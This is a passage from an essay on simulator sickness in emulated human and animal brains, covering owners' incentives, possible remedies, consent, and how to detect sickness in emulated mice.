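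### Would the owners fix it anyway?

Operators can correct software as soon as they find a fault, but how long the woman is sick also depends on how fast the emulation runs. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical. At that speed, she lives through nearly six weeks while an engineer spends an hour repairing the fault. She would probably have adapted to a constant delay after a few days, and the sudden repair could make her sick again. Irregular jitter might have kept her ill for the whole six weeks. A good operator would pause her before looking for the fault.

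Owners also have a selfish reason to care, because a nauseated worker works badly. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) thinks that protection for emulations has to rely on such reasons. Whoever controls an emulation's hardware and software would have power over it, and most people are neither selfless nor cruel, so he wants arrangements that give owners an incentive to look after their emulations. Simulator sickness already seems to give them one.

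An owner gains from preventing sickness only up to a point. If nausea reduced a copy's output by 10 percent, but a more accurate body slowed the whole system by 15 percent, an owner who counted only output would leave the copy sick. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. They would start at the beginning of the working day and end by its close, often after a single task of about an hour. The owner of such a copy would lose a little work to nausea but would never have to deal with symptoms that lasted a month.

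Selection could also hide the problem, because owners would make more copies of the people who worked best in a given simulated body. Some of these people would not get sick, but others would feel dreadful and carry on without complaining. The owner could not tell the two groups apart from their output alone.

Chomanski proposes competition. Emulations who earn money could pay rival agencies to protect them, or move to a jurisdiction that treated them better. He prefers this to licensing or review boards because he finds little solid evidence that existing boards protect research subjects. But moving is especially hard for an emulation whose brain has adapted to a faulty body. A new host would probably run different body software, and better calibration might mean a larger change for her. She could face several days of nausea after leaving a bad owner, and an apathetic kind of motion sickness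 might weaken her will to leave at all. Hosts could make moving easier by agreeing on a standard format for calibration data, so that she could bring her old inner-ear settings and change them slowly.

Many people live with dizziness, and a life with it can be a good one. That is a reason not to delete a dizzy emulation, but it does not entitle anyone to make her dizzy, just as a factory may not damage its workers' inner ears because other people manage without theirs. Some of the patients with persistent rocking could no longer work, and medicine often cannot help them. An engineer may be able to remove the cause of an emulation's symptoms, which if anything makes the duty to do so stronger.

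The case is harder if the woman, like some real patients, had lost the use of both inner ears years before her scan. Her brain would expect no signal from them, so if she turned her head at 50 degrees a second, a perfectly simulated inner ear would create a conflict of the same size. It might also eventually restore her steady vision. Her makers should not switch it on by default just because most people have a working inner ear.

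### What they could change

None of the available remedies is free, and they differ a good deal in how far the woman herself could control them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who could consent |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | She may live more slowly than people outside | She could, once she knew whom she would fall behind |
| Gradual calibration | Days or weeks with a small fault | She could, and she could set the pace |
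| Still periods | Boredom, and little chance to adapt | She could start and end them herself |
| Simulated drugs | Side effects, and a fault that nobody notices | She could, as with ordinary medicine |
| Editing the nausea pathway | A lasting change to her brain, with unknown effects | Only she could, while she was well |
| Pausing | Lost time in the outside world | She could in advance; in an emergency the operator might have to decide |
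| Restoring an earlier state | Everything she has experienced since | She could in advance, and ideally again at the time |

Lockstep is the natural starting point because it keeps slow hardware from delaying her senses, but it doesn't correct a badly calibrated inner ear. If the computer ran at only a third of normal speed, she would also live one day while her family lived three. Sandberg has asked whether emulations have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in the rest of society. A woman whose husband was still alive and biological might prefer a slight visual delay to living more slowly than he does.

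Engineers can calibrate an emulation by adjusting the body until it fits the brain, using the emulation's complaints and eye movements as a guide. Sandberg guesses that new emulations would spend an inordinate amount of time on this, and that helping them would be a lucrative job. Engineers can instead let the brain adapt to the body in small steps, as people did in rotating rooms that sped up gradually.

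The same method would suit removing an old fault. If she has fully adapted to a delay of 100 milliseconds and an engineer removes it overnight, each turn of her head at 50 degrees a second adds 10 degrees of conflict. If he removes 5 milliseconds a day, each turn adds only half a degree, as long as she adapts to each step before the next. Steps of that size are well below what most people notice in a wholly virtual scene. However, the process takes twenty days, during which her view still blurs at the start of a turn. Nobody has tried this with delay, so the evidence from rotating rooms is only an analogy.

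Sandberg also suggests speeding up how the brain learns movement, though he expects some practice would still be necessary. In the earlier model of adaptation, learning four times as fast would cut three days of nausea to 18 hours. But the same change might make her lose old skills faster, and it would be an experiment on her brain.

Keeping still is the simplest remedy, and the only one she can use without help. While her head is still, a delayed image of a motionless room looks the same as a current one. Lying down would therefore relieve nausea caused by delay, but not if one simulated inner ear had failed and made her feel that she was constantly turning. If she lay still all day to avoid nausea, she would hardly adapt, so rest makes most sense while she waits for a repair or between practice sessions.

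Simulated drugs could be more precise than real ones. Sandberg imagines reproducing the effects of alcohol by adjusting certain receptors in the emulated brain, and engineers could block the receptors involved in nausea in the same way. A real drug spreads through the body and takes time to wear off, but engineers could limit a simulated drug to chosen neurons and end its effect at once. This would require a brain model detailed enough to include the receptors. Blocking nausea would also remove the complaints that alert engineers to a fault, so they would need to keep measuring the fault directly.

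Editing the nausea pathway goes further, and the side effects of long-term inhibition in mice suggest that a permanent edit would have unintended effects. It might also stop the nausea that would have made the emulated person complain, while leaving her with blurred vision and a feeling of unreality. An edit would be easier to defend if engineers could reverse it and she had asked for it while she felt well. They could try it on a copy first, but the copy would be someone too, and the original's consent would not cover her.

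Pausing an emulation stops the experience of nausea but does not cure it. Sleep gives a seasick person's brain hours to recover, but a paused brain does not change, so an emulated person would wake up as sick as before. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if somebody uses it to repair something. If nobody may switch off a human patient, nobody may switch off her emulation either, and Sandberg feared that emulated "patients" with no realistic prospect of a cure would accumulate and use up resources. Storing them indefinitely would save those resources, but it would be hard to call that care.

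Restoring an earlier state, the one remedy no doctor can offer, could undo even lasting symptoms. If a week of swaying gravity had left her with a persistent sense of rocking, her makers could repair the gravity and restart her from the day before the fault. She would lose a week of memories, which some human patients might gladly give up to be rid of the rocking. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so she would lose almost no memories if someone caught the fault at once. However, the week of nausea would still have happened to someone who no longer exists or no longer remembers it. Routine restoration would also erase her adaptation each time.

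### Asking her

Consent is a problem here because the emulated woman never agreed to her situation, and no emulation can agree to its own creation. Chomanski compares her with an air passenger, whose life also depends on other people but who chose to board. He notes that consent would be easier if the scanned person and the emulation were the same person, because she could then make contracts for her emulated life before the scan. If they are different people, the original can only say what she thinks somebody very like her would want.

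Before the scan, it is still worth going through the table above with the person to be scanned to find out, for instance, whether she would rather lose a week of memory or risk a month of dizziness. The makers could ask the emulation again soon after she woke, in a plain room with well-tested software, and go by that answer. What she said later, in the middle of a bad spell, would be harder to weigh. Someone who is violently seasick may agree to anything that promises relief, and someone who has become apathetic may agree because she cannot be bothered to object. A request to pause should count even then, since a pause is easy to reverse. A request to edit her brain could wait until she had been paused and repaired and was feeling better.

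### Animals that cannot say they feel sick

The first emulated mammals will probably be laboratory animals, because their brains are smaller and easier to obtain, and they won't be able to ask for a pause. Chomanski points out that they also couldn't hire an agency or move elsewhere. The main American animal welfare law excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most, so extending it to emulations might not help emulated rats and mice. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages, though he acknowledges this would give them an interest in finding abuse. To sue over simulator sickness, they would also need evidence that the animal was sick.

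Some evidence of sickness could come from behaviour. Spun mice moved less, ate less, cooled down and avoided sugar water they had drunk around the time of the spin. In an emulated mouse, the first three signs are unreliable. A mouse with badly calibrated muscles may move less because moving is difficult, and one without simulated hormones or control of body temperature may never cool down. Avoidance of the sugar water is more useful, because the experimenters can test it after replacing the suspect body.

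They could start two copies of the mouse from the same saved state, give both sugar water, and run one in the suspect body and the other in a body they trusted. They would then put both in the trusted body and offer the sugar water again. If only the first copy avoided it, the suspect body would almost certainly be the cause, since the copies were identical until they were put in different bodies. Living mice can't be matched this closely. The test would make one copy sick, if copies can be sick, so the precaution would be a reason to keep it short.

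Eye movements are an appealing sign of discomfort because measuring them requires no training or questions. Demirseren and Adhanom linked an early narrowing of gaze to faster-rising discomfort, and the narrowing may come from an effort to hold a moving image steady. None of the four other eye measures they tried, such as the size and speed of jumps from one spot to the next, predicted discomfort after correction for the number of tests. The link between narrowing and later discomfort held when they used the first two, three or four minutes of data but disappeared with five. The narrowing also did not predict how sick people would end up, which a maker would most want to know.

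Their analysis did not account for head movements, which may have distorted the results. An emulation's makers would not have this problem, because the body software computes the exact angle of the head and eyes. But the finding comes from a small group of people and may not apply to other species. Mice lack the small central area of sharp vision that people point at things, so a narrowing gaze may mean little in them. For most animals, a better measure would be the speed at which the image slips across the retina. It would reveal a faulty reflex or a delayed image, though it could not show that the animal felt ill.

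To find out whether an emulated mouse had been sick, the makers would have to look further into its brain. Spinning activated certain parabrachial neurons in living mice. If the same neurons became active each time the emulated mouse turned its head, and stopped doing so when an engineer corrected the timing, the makers should, under Sandberg's precaution, treat the mouse as having been sick. These neurons also respond to other causes of malaise, so the makers would first have to rule out causes such as a badly simulated gut.
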